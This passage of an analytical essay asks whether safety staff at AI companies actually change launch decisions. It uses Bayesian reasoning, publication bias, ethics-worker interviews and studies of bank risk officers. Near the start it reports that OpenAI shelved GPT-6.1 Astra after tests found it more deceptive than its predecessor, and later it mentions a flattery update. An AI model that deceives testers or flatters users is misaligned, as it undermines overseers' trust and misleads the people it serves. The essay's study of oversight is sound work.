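OpenAI had planned an October launch, so it probably would have released the model otherwise, but it was also under outside pressure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. It adds that Sam Altman had joined calls for slower AI development earlier in the month, so he may have been unusually willing to accept bad news from testers.

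These pressures don't explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while it kept releasing other models. It had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and Israel National News reports that a spokesperson promised more models soon. This is also some evidence against a chip shortage as the reason, although a flagship model may need more chips. The test results best explain why OpenAI singled out this model. The outside pressure may explain why the company held it to such a strict standard, and we can't tell whether the same results would have stopped a launch a year earlier.

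Even if the researchers deserve full credit for the cancellation, its effect was fairly limited. They probably kept a faulty version of GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, but OpenAI did not abandon the work behind it. According to Digital Trends, the company hopes to reuse the base model for future GPT-6 models and is investigating what caused the faults.

OpenAI's preparedness team raised the problem in time, and the company's leaders agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o if the tests were alarming. OpenAI never used this fallback plan, so there is no launch change to credit to the team.

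The team may still have reduced the chance of a bad launch. Suppose there was a 5% chance of an alarming result, and without the plan, leaders would have ignored such a result half the time. If they were certain to keep their word, the plan reduced the chance of a knowingly dangerous launch by 2.5 percentage points. That could matter a lot, although an outsider would have seen the same launch either way. If the leaders would have thought of using the earlier version on their own, the plan added nothing.

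### Putting numbers on incomplete evidence

Outsiders rarely know whether all four conditions hold, so they have to judge how likely staff are to have caused a change. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can help. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if staff caused the change than if something else did.

For illustration, suppose that safety staff cause 30% of launch delays. A company cites safety as the reason for 90% of the delays that staff caused, and for 50% of the others. A memo from safety staff that objects to the launch and predates the decision exists for 80% of the delays that staff caused, and for 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 delays:

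| Evidence | Staff caused it | Something else caused it | Chance that staff caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The company cites safety | 270 | 350 | 44% |
| The company cites safety, and there is an earlier memo | 216 | 70 | 76% |

The company's explanation doesn't help much, because the company would often say the same thing if safety had little to do with the delay. The memo is much stronger evidence, since it is four times as likely to exist if the staff caused the delay than if they didn't. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 that the staff caused the delay by 1.8 for the explanation and by 4 for the memo gives about 3.1 to 1, or 76%.

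The answer also depends on the starting figure. After seeing both pieces of evidence, a sceptic who starts at 10% would reach only 44%, while someone who starts at 50% would reach 88%. People who disagree about safety jobs can therefore read the same memo and still reasonably disagree.

The two pieces of evidence may not be independent. A company whose product is late might cite safety because it has a memo to point to. If memos existed for half of the 350 delays in which the company cited safety but staff weren't the cause, the final figure would be 55% instead of 76%.

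A missing memo can count as evidence, but only if someone has looked for it. If an investigator searched the company's files and found no memo, the figure would fall from 44% to about 16%. An outsider who has never seen the files has no basis for lowering it.

### Which cases become public

Counting known cases is an even less reliable way to judge how much influence safety staff have. Suppose staff quietly fix 20 launches and executives overrule them on another 10. Suppose also that a quiet fix has a 10% chance of becoming public, because nobody involved has much reason to talk about it, while an overruled objection has a 50% chance, because the objector may resign and give interviews.

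Suppose safety staff succeed in changing 20 launch decisions and fail in 10 other cases, and each success has a 10% chance of becoming public while each failure has a 50% chance. On average, the public would hear of 2 successes and 5 failures, so staff would seem to lose more than two-thirds of the time when they actually won two-thirds of the time. Anyone who knew the chances of publicity could correct for this by dividing 2 by 0.1 and 5 by 0.5, but nobody knows them, and they change over time. OpenAI's old exit agreements, for example, probably kept some overruled objections secret.

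Companies create the opposite bias when they advertise their caution. Suppose there were also 10 delays for unrelated reasons, and the company told the public that 4 of them were for safety. The public would now know of 6 apparent successes and 5 failures, but 4 of the successes would be false. This bias could affect Mark Zuckerberg's remark about Muse and Dario Amodei's account of the first Claude.

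The two biases could roughly cancel out, or one could be much larger than the other. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Such cases are rare in the public record, but companies may have shelved other models without outsiders hearing about it.

### Launches planned to pass a review

Safety staff can also change a launch before there is anything to object to. A product manager may never propose a feature she knows reviewers will reject. If she consults them while the product is still an idea, they can help make it safer without delaying the launch.

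The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when product teams came to them this early. But teams often waited until they had trained a model and were about to release it, when changes had to be rushed if they were possible at all. One interviewee, Gabriel, thought early contact would remove most of the anger product teams felt about late suggestions.

This kind of influence doesn't meet the first condition because nobody objects to a planned release. To find it, someone would have to compare a company's early product plans from before and after it introduced its reviews and see which ideas had disappeared.

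But a product that passes a review can still be unsafe. When another interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him whether they needed to score 80% or 85%. A team that designs its product to reach a given score may do little about dangers the test doesn't cover. AI companies also set thresholds in advance for their tests of dangerous abilities, so the same could happen there.

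### One person or the whole team

A safety team can have a large effect on launches while each of its members has a small one. Suppose ten testers work independently, and each has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous fault. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. With nine testers it is about 96%, so the tenth adds only about one percentage point, whereas the first tester at a company would add 30.

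In practice the tenth tester might add even less, because colleagues who use the same methods tend to miss the same faults. But she could add much more if she knows something the others don't, as the chemists who tested GPT-4 did.

Credit is also hard to assign when several people were each necessary. If a tester finds a fault, her manager reports it accurately, and an executive postpones the launch, each of them can truthfully say the delay would not have happened without them. If all three list it as an achievement, someone who adds up the lists will count three delays instead of one.

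A team's past success also doesn't reliably predict what a new member could achieve. Much of the influence that Ali and colleagues describe came from personal relationships. Frequent reorganisations disrupted those relationships; one intern had three bosses in three months.

### Interviews with AI ethics staff

The study by Ali and colleagues helps explain how internal influence works, though its subjects mostly dealt with fairness and everyday harms. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics workers. The 25 included four people who worked on machine learning without an ethics role, to show how colleagues saw the ethics workers. The study also drew on about 40 hours of public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

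Most product teams were friendly to the ethics workers, but this gave the workers little power. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said nobody was hostile, but teams would tell her they had no time because they had to launch. Morgan, a former engineer, said sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a product launch.

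The ethics workers could rarely order a change, so they relied on persuasion. Dave found out who had the most influence on a product team and made sure they were in the room when he presented his results. James, an intern at a company that made money by keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Testers of OpenAI's flattery update were in a similar position, with only their impressions to set against good engagement figures.

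Some of them also felt that speaking up was risky. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left partly because he expected to be the one who had to call for stopping a launch, and he would have had no protection if he did.

These interviews support the critics' claim that launch dates usually come first, and Neel Nanda's claim that people who understand an organisation can get things done in it. But they can't show how often staff changed a launch, because the study didn't count launches and the interviewees were describing their own work. Many people refused to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who couldn't talk may have had quite different experiences.

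### Bank risk officers

Banks are easier to study statistically because there are many of them and their losses are public. Bank risk officers also have a similar job to safety staff, since they are supposed to restrain colleagues who can earn more by taking chances.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US banking companies from 1995 to 2010. They gave each bank a yearly score based on six facts:

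- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

A bank's "tail risk" was its average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average across banks was 4.7%. An increase of one standard deviation in a bank's score, a fairly typical difference between banks, went with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the next year, which means an average fall of about 4.4% to 4.1% instead of 4.7%. The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in how cautious banks are. Banks with higher scores before the financial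 crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

A bank's leaders might become more cautious, and so both lower its risks and promote its risk officer. The officer could then seem to have caused a change that the executives already wanted. Ellul and Yerramilli consider this very difficult to separate from a real effect of risk officers, though their further tests suggest that it can't explain the whole result.

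*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used a change in US law to approximate an experiment. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The study covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Some already complied with the law, while others had to change. The study compared how risk changed in these two groups, and also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it.

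Neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that the officers increased it. Yet bank risk fell after the law passed, so anyone who compared only the years before and after could easily have credited the new officers. The same mistake is possible with an AI company that hires a safety team and later becomes more cautious for other reasons.

The two studies are compatible. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and independent a bank's risk managers were, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured the effect of having risk managers at all, at banks that appointed them only once the law required it. Risk officers may help when a bank wants them and gives them real authority, but do little when it appoints them to satisfy a regulator. If so, the rank and powers of a safety job would matter more to someone considering it than whether the company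 has a safety team.

Risk officers may also have made some banks more reckless. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives, a type of financial contract, rose sharply after many of them appointed chief risk officers. According to the American Sociological Association, the officers came to promote derivatives as a way to take as much risk as was allowed. Pernell also thinks having such an officer may have encouraged other managers to be less careful. Executives at an AI company could similarly approve a riskier launch because they trust the safety team to have caught any problems. A full account of the team's effect would have to weigh those launches against the ones it made safer.

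AI companies are harder to study in this way because there are only a few leading ones, each with a small number of major launches, and the worst harms their safety staff try to prevent have not happened. Illinois will require independent audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but probably too few companies are close to that limit for a comparison like the one with banks.

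### Records that would settle the AI cases

Most of the uncertainty about particular launches comes from missing documents. These would help the most:

- **The launch plan**, with dates, from before safety staff raised any concern. It would establish what the company meant to do.
- **The staff's original recommendation** and every later version, to show what they asked for and whether anyone softened it.
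- **The decision-maker's reply**, to show that the recommendation arrived and how that person answered it.
- **The test scores**, along with the passing mark that the company had set beforehand.
- **Advice from other departments**, including lawyers, press officers and the people who allocate chips, to check the rival causes.
- **A list of every launch that staff reviewed**, including those that went ahead unchanged, to correct for the cases that never become public.

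The most useful records for GPT-6.1 Astra would be its scores on the two safety tests where it did worse than GPT-6 Astra, and any recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. For the GPT-4o fallback, the most useful records would be any messages in which Murati and the preparedness team agreed on it, especially if those messages defined what counted as an alarming result. Comparing the two versions of Bard's risk evaluation could settle whether Jen Gennai played down the dangers or corrected mistakes.

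A company could also collect evidence about the fourth condition during each launch. The executive in charge would write down what she intended to do, and why, before reading the safety staff's recommendation. Comparing these notes with the final decisions would show how often the recommendations changed her mind. Outside assessors could check the notes and publish only the totals, which would protect the company's product plans. The notes would still miss safety work from earlier in development, and an executive who wanted to seem careful could write down a more cautious plan than she had.
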